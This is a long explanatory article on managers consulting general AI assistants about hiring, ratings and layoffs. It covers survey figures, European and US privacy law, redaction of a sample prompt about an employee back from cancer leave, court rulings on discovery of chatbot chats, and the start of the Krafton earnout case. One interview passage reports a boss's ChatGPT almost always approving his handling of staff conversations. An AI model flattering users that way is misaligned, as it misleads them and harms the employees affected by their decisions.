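# Language models as confidential advisors on personnel decisions: risks and expected behavior

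## What informal advice on personnel decisions is and how common it is

Managers now ask ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and other general AI chat products whom to hire, how to rate someone, whom to dismiss and how to open a hard conversation. In a typical case, a manager has to cut one post from a small team. She pastes her notes on three team members into a chat, with a few lines on each about missed deadlines, sick days and a quarrel in March, and asks whom to let go. A few seconds later she has a ranking with reasons. Her employer did not buy the product for this purpose, and neither the HR department nor the three team members know she asked.

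The product she used is an *assistant*, a general-purpose language model product that people use through chat and that was not built or sold for personnel decisions. A language model is software that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. A *personnel decision* is a decision to hire, rate, pay, promote, discipline, lay off or dismiss someone. Her consultation was *informal use* because it took place outside any purchase, approval or audit by her employer. The usual alternative is a *procured tool*, software that an employer buys for personnel decisions, usually with a contract and a review, and sometimes with a bias audit, which checks whether outcomes differ between groups such as men and women. Each of the three people in her notes is an *absent employee*, a worker or applicant under discussion who takes no part in the conversation and usually does not know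 of it.

The same software can be approved for one purpose and used informally for another. Many employers license Copilot for email and spreadsheets, but a manager who uses it to choose which of three people to lay off is using it informally unless the employer approved that purpose too.

A manager's conversation with a language model about an employee can be "confidential" in two senses. First, the manager expects it to stay secret, and writes as she might speak to a trusted colleague in private. That expectation may be wrong, as it was when the ChatGPT conversations of the chief executive of Krafton, a game publisher, came out in a lawsuit. Second, the employee does not know about the conversation, and so cannot correct a date or explain the sick days. This is true even when the employer's IT staff can read the chat and the manager has no secrecy.

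Employers can also be unaware that their staff use chatbots for personnel matters. In a US labor case, the company Autofit had stated in writing that it dismissed a worker for sharing pay details, an unlawful reason. Its witness then testified that ChatGPT had written the sentence, according to the law firm Parsons Behle's article *"It Wasn't Me, It Was ChatGPT" Doesn't Fly*. She had told no one about ChatGPT's role until the company prepared her to testify, according to the legal news site Above the Law. The judge did not believe that ChatGPT had added the part about pay without her help.

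### What the assistant has to go on

An assistant has at most three sources of information about the three team members: the text the manager types or pastes into the prompt, any files she attaches (such as last year's reviews or a sales spreadsheet), and, in products that offer it, stored memory. Stored memory consists of notes or passages from her earlier chats that the product gives the model along with her new question. If she complained about one of the three in April, the product may include that complaint as background in the layoff chat, and she may not notice. The rest of the answer comes from the model's training, which covers a lot about layoffs in general but usually nothing about these three people.

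The assistant lacks most of the information a careful HR officer would ask for. It cannot observe the workplace, so it cannot check whether a missed deadline was realistic or who was covering for whom. It has no account from the employee, and it has no record of how the employer handled comparable cases unless the manager supplies one. A product connected to company mail or documents has more to draw on, but it still lacks anything that nobody wrote down, such as a quarrel.

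Joel Pipher, a vice president at The Predictive Index, made a similar complaint in HCAMag's *Should managers be using AI for difficult conversations?* He said that AI "knows nothing about the person on the other side of the table" and gives every manager the same generic answer. His company sells behavioral assessments to employers and has an interest in selling the missing information, so his view deserves some skepticism. The first claim is true of any assistant that has only the manager's notes. The second seems wrong, or at least about the lesser problem, because answers vary with the prompt, and two managers who describe the same employee differently can get different advice.

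### The checks that informal use skips

Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, recommends that they use AI in managing people only for approved, clearly defined purposes, vet each potential use with legal counsel, train their staff and write down the rules. It also warns that some uses can trigger bias audit requirements. Buying a tool gives an employer natural occasions to take these steps, because someone has to approve the purchase. The table compares the two routes from the first idea to the finished decision. The middle column describes a purchase done properly, though many purchases fall short of this standard.

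| Step | Procured tool | Informal use |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The employer settles which decisions the tool may inform | The manager settles it as she types |
| Vetting | HR, IT and lawyers examine the tool before anyone relies on it | Nobody examines the assistant for this purpose |
| Contract | The seller accepts terms on storing and using employee data | The assistant's general terms apply, sometimes those of a personal account |
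| Bias check | The employer or an outside auditor may compare outcomes across groups | Nobody collects the outcomes |
| Training | Users learn what the output means and where it fails | The manager works it out alone |
| Input | Every person goes in with the same fields | Notes differ in length, date and tone from person to person |
| Notice | Applicants or staff may learn that software plays a part | The absent employee hears nothing |
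| Record | The employer keeps the scores and can revisit a disputed one | The only record may be a chat in the manager's account |

These checks allow someone other than the manager to find out if a procured tool is inaccurate, though a tool can pass them and still be inaccurate. A bias audit, for example, needs a list of decisions and their results. When forty managers in one company each ask an assistant about their own teams, no such list exists, and a bias against one group could affect all forty conversations undetected.

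### How many managers do this

The figure that news outlets and law firms quote most comes from a June 2025 survey of 1,342 US managers, which the polling platform Pollfish ran online for the career site Resume Builder. Respondents had to be at least 25, work full-time as managers with people reporting to them, have a household income of at least $75,000 and at least an associate degree (a two-year college degree), and work at a company with more than 11 employees.

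The headline said that 6 in 10 managers rely on AI for decisions about their direct reports. That number is the product of two answers. About 65% of the managers said they use AI tools at work, and 94% of those said they use them for decisions about the people who report to them. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.94 gives 0.61, or roughly 820 of the 1,342. The percentages that made the news describe this smaller group:

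| Managers who said they use AI to determine | Among those who use AI to manage people | Among all managers surveyed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Raises | 78% | about 48% |
| Promotions | 77% | about 47% |
| Layoffs | 66% | about 40% |
| Dismissals | 64% | about 39% |

The managers who use AI mostly relied on assistants, with 53% naming ChatGPT as the tool they rely on most, 29% Copilot and 16% Gemini. Only 32% of those who use AI to manage people had received formal training in doing so ethically, while 43% had received informal guidance and 24% nothing. These figures don't fully isolate informal use, because a majority also said that their company encourages them to use AI in managing people, and some of those companies may well have approved the product and the purpose.

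Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* pointed out that the data don't show what managers meant when they said they "use AI to determine" layoffs. They could be organizing material for performance reviews or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off next. The Hill's *Managers are using AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs* drew the same distinction between sorting metrics and typing "Should I fire Steve?" The rest of the questionnaire makes it more likely that managers interpreted the phrase loosely, since it lists these decisions with creating training materials (97%), building development plans (94%) and drafting performance improvement plans (88%). A manager who had already decided to dismiss someone and only wanted help wording the letter could easily have said yes.

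The dismissal figure is also too high to take literally. It would mean that nearly two in five of all the managers surveyed had let AI help determine a firing less than three years after ChatGPT came out, and many managers go that long without firing anyone. Some respondents must have been counting help with drafting, or describing what they would be willing to do.

The claim that more than one in five managers let AI make final decisions without human input is open to similar doubt. The 5% who said "all the time" and the 16% who said "often" are again shares of the managers who use AI to manage people, and together they make up about 13% of everyone surveyed. Nearly all the managers also said they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation, which would require looking at it first.

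A career site sponsored the survey, and such a site gains readers from a startling number about bosses and AI, as this one did by spreading widely. That doesn't show that anyone distorted the data, but a sponsor's interest in readers can affect which questions a survey includes and which answer goes in the headline. The screening of respondents matters more. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), written for the polling company Gallup, reported that people who use AI at work are more likely to hold good jobs already. A survey limited to managers with a degree and a comfortable household income therefore selects for AI users.

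Larger surveys of the whole workforce suggest how much this could matter. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026, which found that 45% of workers use AI for their jobs at least monthly. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) gives a figure of 28% for weekly use, from a study by Gallup and two organizations concerned with jobs and workers, Jobs for the Future and The Families & Workers Fund. The two figures are compatible, since weekly users also count as monthly users. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reported a much higher figure, 79%, from another Pollfish survey, this one of 1,068 full-time workers in computer-based jobs and sponsored by Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software. Surveying only people who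 work at computers probably explains most of the gap.

Managers use AI more than their staff do, so the workforce figures cannot simply replace Resume Builder's 65%. In July 2025, within weeks of the Resume Builder survey, the research and advisory firm Gartner found that 46% of managers were experimenting with AI to improve their work, compared with 26% of employees. Gartner's question was different from Resume Builder's, but if 46% were the right starting point and the 94% still applied, the headline figure would have been about 43% of managers instead of 61%.

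Newer surveys cover narrower tasks, and all of them have sponsors with something to sell. A July 2026 survey by The Predictive Index of 399 managers and 208 chief executives and other business leaders comes closest to measuring informal use, because it covered *public* AI tools. According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, 44% of the managers had entered employee names and performance details into such tools, and only 45% of the organizations had a formal written policy on AI in performance management. CIO Dive also reports that 72% of managers called public AI tools useful for preparing difficult conversations, but Manning, in *Executives Overestimate Manager Readiness for Hard Conversations*, reports that 72% used them for that, so it is unclear whether the figure measures use or perceived usefulness.

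In October 2026 TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported on a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway. Of those managers, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, 31% to resolve a team conflict and 27% to help write an uncomfortable conversation. TechRadar described the 33% as a slight fall from 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. The earlier figure appears to come from a survey of 1,000 US professionals by ZeroBounce, an email-verification company, which TechRadar had covered in *Huge numbers of managers admit to using AI*. The two figures do not establish a trend because the surveys had different sponsors and samples.

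HiBob, a seller of HR software, surveyed HR professionals and published the highest recent figures for AI use in the decisions themselves. The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026) reports the shares for AI "informing" a decision as 64% for performance ratings, 51% for promotions, 50% for pay rises and 42% for redundancies. HR professionals are the people most likely to have a procured tool, and HiBob's figures do not separate use of such tools from informal use of a chatbot, so they are little evidence of how line managers use a chatbot on their own.

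On this evidence, between a third and a half of US managers have probably consulted an AI tool about a personnel matter, mostly for help with wording and preparation. We don't know how many have asked an assistant to choose who loses their job, but Resume Builder's 39 to 40% is best read as an upper limit.

### The shared accounts

Some accounts of the practice come from employees. At the end of June 2026 the technology site Futurism published interviews with workers whose bosses had come to depend on chatbots. *"AI-galna" chefer får anställda att säga upp sig* (Stenlund, 2026) retells the story of one of them, a lawyer at a US legal-technology company. In this account, the chief executive began by using ChatGPT for emails and internal messages, then required all staff to discuss their ideas with it before meetings, and later used it to decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss. Employees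 could open his conversations because several people shared each subscription. The Japanese site TechFeed adds that the company had three such subscriptions, and that staff began checking the chats to learn in advance who would be fired and who promoted.

An IT worker at another company told Futurism that his boss pasted nearly every conversation with employees and managers into ChatGPT and asked whether he had handled it well. ChatGPT almost always said yes. The worker later asked an AI tool about his own annual bonus of $120, and it replied that many employees would see that as symbolic or insulting. He shared the reply with his boss and the company's owner, and lost his job soon afterwards.

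The story spread under headlines such as IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'* (2026), but every retelling is based on the one Futurism article. That article relies on a handful of people with grievances, several of whom had quit over the matter, and its reporter was looking for bosses obsessed with AI. The interviews therefore cannot show how often any of this happens. However, a manager's private consultation can easily reach the people it concerns, as it did in the lawyer's company through a shared login.

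## What a manager may tell an assistant about an employee

A manager who pastes notes about an employee into ChatGPT is sharing them with another company. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a general data protection law covers nearly everything she could type about the employee. In the United States, a few narrower rules protect medical and family details, while protection for most other information depends on contracts and promises.

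### Who is responsible for the prompt in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and the UK has kept a close copy since leaving the EU. Most duties fall on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to use the data. A *processor* handles data for the controller, under its instructions.

A manager who uses her private account probably does not become the controller herself. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) presume that when employees process personal data in the course of the organization's activities, they do so under the organization's control. The exception is an employee who exceeds her authority and uses the data for her own purposes, for instance to set up a company. Choosing whom to lay off is the employer's business, even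 if the manager does it on a phone she pays for herself. A manager collecting information to use against a personal rival would come closer to the exception.

*Beslissing 10/2026 van 27 januari 2026*, a decision by Belgium's data protection authority (Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit, 2026), applied this presumption to a manager who shared WhatsApp messages. A student worker had exchanged messages with her manager and then resigned by WhatsApp. The manager posted screenshots in a work group with her name visible. The authority found no legal ground for sharing them and held the employer responsible, even though the company had a worldwide data protection policy and mandatory yearly privacy training. It issued a warning. The decision is preliminary and the employer had admitted the facts, so the harder arguments went untested. Still, the reasoning about who is responsible for a manager's actions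 applies equally to a manager who pastes the same messages into a chatbot.

Regulators also treat this kind of pasting as a *personal data breach*, in which someone gains access to personal data without permission. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), reported several breach notifications about staff who had entered personal data into chatbots. In one case, a worker at a medical practice entered patients' medical data against the employer's instructions, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. Denmark's regulator, Datatilsynet, described many more in *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), and in most of those cases the organization already had rules against the practice.

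These reports mostly involve citizens, patients and customers, but staff data leaks the same way. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that employees of the Dutch city of Eindhoven uploaded more than 1,000 documents to public AI sites in a single month, including internal reports, CVs and other files about residents and colleagues. The city asked OpenAI to delete the files but had received no confirmation as of June 2026. Under the GDPR, a controller normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But when employees use AI tools informally, the employer usually never learns of the breach.

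### Legal ground, purpose and health data

A controller needs one of six legal grounds for each use of personal data. Consent is a poor fit here, because nobody has asked the employee and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The most likely ground is *legitimate interests*, which requires that the employer has a real interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the employee's interests do not outweigh it. An employer has a real interest in its managers writing fair reviews, but it tends to fail the second requirement, because the manager can often get the same advice without sharing a name or a diagnosis.

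*Purpose limitation* bars an employer from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. HR records sick days to pay people and arrange cover, but the manager in the layoff example used them as a criterion for choosing whom to lay off. Her notes on missed deadlines are easier to defend because she kept them to assess work. *Data minimisation* limits even those notes to what the question requires, so she should leave out the quarrel in March unless it bears on the choice.

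The GDPR sets stricter rules for *special-category data*, which includes health, trade union membership, ethnic origin, religion, genetic data and sexual orientation. An employer cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to process this data and must also meet one of a closed list of exceptions, such as fulfilling a duty under employment law, assessing fitness for work through a health professional, or defending a legal claim. A UK employer using the employment-law exception generally also needs a written policy. The exceptions easily cover a referral to an occupational health doctor, but they probably don't cover a manager asking ChatGPT for a second opinion.

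Health data is also a wider category than many managers assume. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer had disclosed health data by writing on a web page that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. A manager's comment that an employee is "back part-time after being ill" would also be health data.

### When the provider is not a processor

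The GDPR requires a controller to have a binding written contract with a processor before passing it data. The provider's standard terms can be enough. In one European Data Protection Board example, a company accepts a cloud provider's non-negotiable terms, and the provider remains only a processor as long as it stores the data solely on the company's behalf. An employer can get such a contract with a business account.

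When a manager uses a private account, the employer has no contract with the provider, because the manager accepted the terms as a consumer. If the provider also uses her chats to improve its own models, it is processing the data for its own purpose and, by the Board's reasoning, is a controller for that use. The employer has then disclosed an employee's data to an independent company and needs a legal ground for that disclosure.

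The Board also reserves certain decisions to the controller, including which data to use, how long to keep them and who may see them. On a private account, all of this depends on the manager's settings and the provider's terms. In *Managing Shadow AI's Hidden Data Breach Risk*, Wiewiórowski, the head of the EU institutions' data protection watchdog, adds that unapproved tools lack agreed safeguards for sending data abroad.

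### The narrower American rules

No general federal privacy statute covers what a US manager types about an employee. HIPAA, the health privacy law, applies to health care providers, insurers and their contractors. It excludes records that an employer holds in its role as an employer.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers with at least 15 employees to keep medical information that they obtain through a medical examination or inquiry in separate, confidential files. Employers may tell a manager about necessary work restrictions and accommodations, tell first-aid staff what they might need to know in an emergency, and give records to government investigators. The statute dates from 1990 and does not list chatbot providers as permitted recipients or directly address their use. Because employers do store medical files with outside vendors, a court might treat entering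 the information into a business chatbot account as storage, but entering it into a private account as disclosure.

How a manager learned of an employee's illness can determine whether the manager may tell an assistant about it. In *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012), a supervisor emailed a worker to ask why he had not come in, and the worker replied by describing his migraines. A federal appeals court held that the question was not a medical inquiry, so the ADA's confidentiality rule did not apply to the answer. The rule therefore protects a diagnosis from an accommodation file but may not protect the same diagnosis if the employee volunteered it in casual conversation.

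Two other federal laws cover some of what the ADA does not. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act treats a relative's illness as genetic information about the employee. A manager who happens to hear that an employee's mother had cancer has not broken the law, but the employer may not disclose it, with a few exceptions, even if it was never written down. Rules under the Family and Medical Leave Act require employers to keep confidential the medical certificates and histories that support a leave request.

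California protects employee data more than any other state. Its consumer privacy act has covered employees of larger businesses since January 2023. The act requires employers to give notice, limit their use of the data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and have a contract with any service provider that receives it. Most other states with general privacy laws exempt employment data, so in much of the country a manager can give an assistant a harsh account of a named employee's missed deadlines without violating any privacy statute.

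### Promises to complainants and witnesses

Contracts cover some of what the statutes leave out. A manager's employment contract usually forbids her to pass internal information to outsiders, and a settlement with a departing employee may forbid the company to discuss its terms. Even without a contract, English law can impose a duty of confidence on someone who receives confidential information in circumstances that call for secrecy, and using the information without permission can breach that duty.

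Telling an assistant about an employee is riskier during a workplace investigation. An employer rarely promises a complainant complete secrecy, because it has to put the allegation to the accused, but it normally promises to tell only those who need to know. A manager who pastes three witness statements into an assistant and asks who is lying has extended that group to a software company and possibly its reviewers. EU law is stricter about *whistleblowers*, people who report certain breaches of law through protected channels. Only the staff authorized to handle the report may learn the reporter's identity, unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case.

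Deleting names does little to protect witnesses. If only two people were in the room, a sentence about what "the other person" heard identifies the witness to the accused, who has the strongest motive to retaliate.

### What the account changes

The table compares personal and business ChatGPT accounts as of late 2026. It draws on OpenAI's consumer and business help pages, including *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, and on the OpenAI Academy training site.

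| | Personal account | Business or Enterprise account |
|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Possible unless the user opts out | Off unless the organization opts in |
| Keeping ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | The same by default; an Enterprise owner can set a period of 90 days or more |
| After deletion | Up to 30 days, longer for security or legal reasons | Generally the same |
| Memory | The user manages it | The user manages it; a Business workspace owner can switch it off for everyone |
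| Employer's access | None through the account | Administrators may be able to read, export and delete chats, depending on plan and settings |

Deleting a chat may not delete everything a manager shared in it. If she uploaded an employee's review from last year, it can remain as a separately saved file, and OpenAI warns that a memory saved from the chat can remain too. A *temporary chat* avoids some of this. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company does not train on it but may keep a copy for up to 30 days. Deletion also has legal exceptions. For example, a court order in the New York Times lawsuit required OpenAI to keep consumer chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

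People may also read the chats. OpenAI allows authorized staff and contractors to see consumer content to investigate abuse, answer support requests, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a 404 Media investigation of this review. According to the investigation, contractors don't see usernames but can see a summary of the user's stored memories, which sometimes indicates what the user has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. A filter removes personal details first, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can miss uncommon identifiers. It could therefore miss a description such as "the analyst who came back after chemotherapy."

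Other providers also treat consumer and business use differently. Microsoft, for example, acts as a processor for Copilot when people use it through a work account. Among consumer services, Anthropic has people review chats from users who switch the setting on and says it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats, as Constantin also reports. Providers can keep chats much longer than OpenAI's 30 days. Anthropic's consumer terms of autumn 2025 allowed it to keep them for up to five years if the user permitted training. Google's privacy notice that year allowed up to three years for chats that reviewers had seen, even after the user deleted them.

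A business account is usually safer for the absent employee, because it comes with a contract and conversations are not used for training by default. It is worse for a manager who wants to keep the conversation secret from her employer. ConductAtlas (2026), which archives changes to companies' terms, recorded a rewrite of OpenAI's Enterprise privacy page on May 28, 2026. The new wording lets workspace administrators view, export and delete conversations that, under the old wording, only the users themselves could view within the organization. On the smaller Business plan, colleagues cannot automatically open each other's chats and usage analytics do not reveal them, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. But the privacy policy that ConductAtlas quotes allows administrators of business accounts in general to access content.

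If a manager joins her employer's ChatGPT Business workspace and chooses to merge her personal account into it, all her earlier private conversations and memories move there too, and OpenAI offers no way to undo the merge.

### A prompt about an employee back from sick leave

Suppose a manager types the following in early December:

> Maria Keller, 52, is the senior analyst in my payroll team of eight. She came back on November 3 after twelve weeks off with breast cancer, which her mother had too. She's on reduced hours until January and the medication makes her tired. She has made three errors since she got back, and Tom told me in confidence that he's covering for her. She's also our union rep. I have to rate her year by Friday. Do I put "below expectations", and how do I tell her?

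Most of this should not go to an assistant, whatever the account.

| What to remove | Why | What can stand in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Name, age, job title | The advice does not depend on them | "An employee" |
| Cancer, medication, tiredness | Special-category data in Europe; possibly confidential under US law | "Approved leave", with no reason given |
| The mother's illness | Genetic information under US law | Nothing |
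| Union role | Special-category data in Europe | Nothing |
| Tom's remark | He spoke in confidence, and the manager has not checked it | What the work records show |
| Exact dates | They match the absence calendar | Rough lengths of time |

The dates deserve some care, because they contain the most useful fact in the prompt. If Maria worked from January until the second week of August, she worked about 31 weeks before her leave and about five since. All three errors fall in those last five weeks out of 36. The manager can keep that proportion and drop the calendar:

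> An employee worked about 36 weeks of the review year, with approved leave in between, and is now on reduced hours. Their work was accurate before the leave but has had three errors in the five weeks since. What should I check before settling the annual rating, and how do I raise the errors in the review meeting?

Maria is still identifiable. Three yes-or-no facts can pick one person out of eight if each halves the remaining group, but here one fact is enough because only one person on the team has just come back from a long absence. Anyone who knows whose account this is and who was away can name her, including Tom, the HR department and the workspace administrator. A contractor reading the chat without that knowledge probably couldn't, unless the memory summary mentioned her from an earlier conversation.

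Removing the name therefore gives the manager *pseudonymous* data, which someone with additional information can still connect to a person. The GDPR still applies to this data when the employer holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted that such data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. But Constantin explains that the court assessed the duty to inform people about recipients from the controller's perspective, at the time of collection. An employer could not escape that duty by arguing that OpenAI cannot identify Maria. UK courts need not follow the ruling, though they may take it into account.

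The redaction does limit what a reader could learn. Maria's colleagues already know that she was away. They could learn from the second prompt that her manager doubts her recent work, which would be unpleasant for her, but they could not learn about her diagnosis, her mother's illness or what Tom said.

Removing those details also means losing some good advice. Given the full story, a capable assistant could point out that treatment may explain the errors, that UK law counts cancer as a disability from the day of diagnosis, and that a low rating for a union representative could look like retaliation. Given the redacted prompt, it will more likely give a general reminder to avoid penalizing the leave and to ask whether the employee needs support. That reminder addresses many of the same concerns but is easier to ignore.

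The manager can make up for part of the loss with facts about the work, such as how many errors the rest of the team made in the same five weeks, whether the task changed while Maria was away, and whether anyone retrained her on it. These facts reveal nothing about her health, and they help more with the rating than her diagnosis would. Whether her medication explains the errors and whether she should have a lighter load until January are questions for Maria and for HR or an occupational health doctor, who have rules for handling medical facts.

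## Who can read the conversation later

The manager who removes Maria's diagnosis from a prompt limits what a later reader can learn, but she cannot control who reads the chat. If Maria disputes the rating, or a dismissal based on it, her lawyer may be able to obtain the chat through a lawsuit. In the EU and the UK, she can ask her employer for it without suing.

### What an American court can require

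During *discovery* in a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests, as long as the effort is proportionate to the case. If the dispute is about why a manager dismissed an employee, a chat in which she asked whether to dismiss him is relevant.

*Algorithms as Exhibit A*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives an example of a damaging prompt: "How do I terminate a pregnant employee without getting sued for discrimination?" A manager with a sound reason for the dismissal might type this because she wants to obey the law, but a jury could read it as a plan to get away with discrimination. The firm adds that people are often more candid in prompts than in email, and that employment cases can depend on intent.

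A chat on a private account can still be obtained in a lawsuit. An employee who uses a chatbot for work creates discoverable material even on a personal license, unless a lawyer is directing the work, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable*. The employer may object that it doesn't control the account. OpenAI did so when the New York Times requested its employees' direct messages on X, citing a California law that bars employers from asking for access to workers' social media. The court rejected the argument, according to SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang*. Courts differ on how far an employer controls its employees' accounts, but the plaintiff's lawyer can also subpoena the manager directly.

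Two legal protections can allow a party to withhold a document from the other side in a lawsuit. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. *Work-product protection* covers material prepared because of a current or expected lawsuit. The other side can overcome work-product protection more easily than privilege, but showing the material to an outsider is less likely to end it.

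### The Claude documents in Heppner

Bradley Heppner was an executive whom federal prosecutors charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that neither privilege nor work-product protection kept prosecutors from reading them.

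He found at least two of the three elements of privilege missing:

- **A lawyer.** Claude is not one, and Rakoff considered this enough to defeat the claim.
- **Confidentiality.** Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' chats and to disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
- **The purpose of getting legal advice.** Rakoff called this a closer question, because Heppner said he had used Claude in order to talk to his lawyers. But they had not told him to do so, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

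Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers. Rakoff added in a footnote that Heppner had also given up the privilege over anything his lawyers told him that he typed into Claude. A manager who pastes the company lawyer's email into a personal account runs the same risk, although the company could argue that she had no authority to give up its privilege.

Rakoff also refused work-product protection, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) called this part of the ruling surprising. The federal rule for civil cases expressly covers material that a party prepares, with or without a lawyer.

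The ruling concerns a criminal defendant who used a public tool under consumer terms without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff left open whether Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told the client to use it. The National Law Review suggests that different privacy terms would also change the analysis. Those terms would help with confidentiality, but a manager who asks a business account for legal advice on her own initiative would still fail on Rakoff's first ground, because Claude is not a lawyer.

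### Rulings that protect people preparing a lawsuit

Rakoff announced his decision in court on February 10, 2026. The same day, Patti (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, ruled the other way on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment discrimination case. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti denied the request. He held that it came too late and sought material of little or no relevance, and that work-product protection covered the material anyway. He described ChatGPT and similar programs as "tools, not persons," and showing work product to an outsider ends the protection only if the outsider is an adversary or likely to pass it to one.

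The same order protected two of Gilbarco's internal investigation reports. Patti read them privately and concluded that the company's compliance staff had prepared them in anticipation of litigation, not in the ordinary course of business. Most managers' chats with an assistant would not qualify for this protection because they are part of ordinary work, such as deciding how to rate an employee.

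A second employment case, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), followed in Colorado. Archie Morgan, a manager who says his employer dismissed him because of his race and national origin, was also representing himself. Dominguez Braswell held that work-product protection could cover his use of AI. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyer, whereas Morgan was his own advocate. She also doubted that passing information through a company's servers ends all expectation of privacy, since Gmail messages pass through them too.

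Morgan still had to name any AI tool he had used with confidential material, and the judge barred him from putting more of it into mainstream chatbots. The protective order counts private personnel information as confidential. Once a manager's notes on her team are part of a lawsuit, such an order can prohibit putting them into a chatbot, even if no statute stopped her from doing so before.

Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* discusses two state court decisions from June 2026 that reached similar results. In Texas, a judge privately reviewed an executive's ChatGPT conversations and accepted that they could be work product, Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court* explains. But he ordered disclosure of the discovery material the executive had shared with ChatGPT, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI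 Prompts* (2026). A day later, a New York court blocked subpoenas for a litigant's prompts, uploads and outputs. The other side had sought the chats directly from OpenAI, The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* reports.

All these people were already fighting a lawsuit or expected one. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* contrasts them with a current employee who uses ChatGPT to write a discrimination complaint to HR. If that employee doesn't yet expect a lawsuit, the chat has no work-product protection. The same reasoning applies to the manager on the other side of the complaint.

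Judges have also ordered disclosure of prompts that formed part of the reasoning in dispute. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that the AI prompts an expert witness had used to narrow down the defendants' documents were part of her method and therefore discoverable, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge also treated prompts from an expert's team as part of the basis for the expert's opinions, and that nobody had kept a complete record of them. Managers don't have the disclosure duties of expert witnesses, but if a manager asked an assistant to rank three people and laid off the one ranked last, the prompt is part of how she made the decision.

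The table applies these rulings to four chats a manager might have. The answers are predictions, since none of the cases involved a line manager's chat about a subordinate.

| The manager's chat | Attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection |
|---|---|---|
| She asks whom to lay off, and nobody has threatened a claim | No | No |
| A dismissed employee threatens to sue, and she asks an assistant on her own how strong the case is | No | Courts disagree |
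| The company's lawyer tells her to use an approved account to organize the facts for the defense | Arguable | Likely |
| She pastes the lawyer's advice into her personal account | The company may lose it | May survive |

### The Krafton case

The fullest public record of an executive using an AI assistant for a personnel decision comes from a Delaware case, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) decided its first phase on March 16, 2026, after a three-day trial.

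Krafton, a South Korean game publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It also promised an *earnout* of up to $250 million, an extra payment that depended on the studio's later results. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to the maximum at about $150 million in revenue. The contract left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, which the contract limited to serious matters such as fraud, a felony or intentional dishonesty.

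In May 2025 the studio was preparing an early release of its game *Subnautica 2*. Krafton's finance team projected an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case, about twice the $93.5 million at which Krafton valued the studio. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying it would make him look like a "pushover" and began to consider dismissing the three men.

On June 2, Kim's head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned him over Slack that a dismissal for cause would probably not remove the earnout and could expose Krafton to "lawsuit and reputation risk." Kim then asked ChatGPT, which gave a similar answer. He complained to Park that ChatGPT had started answering that the earnout was difficult to cancel, and that under this contract Krafton could "only be dragged around."

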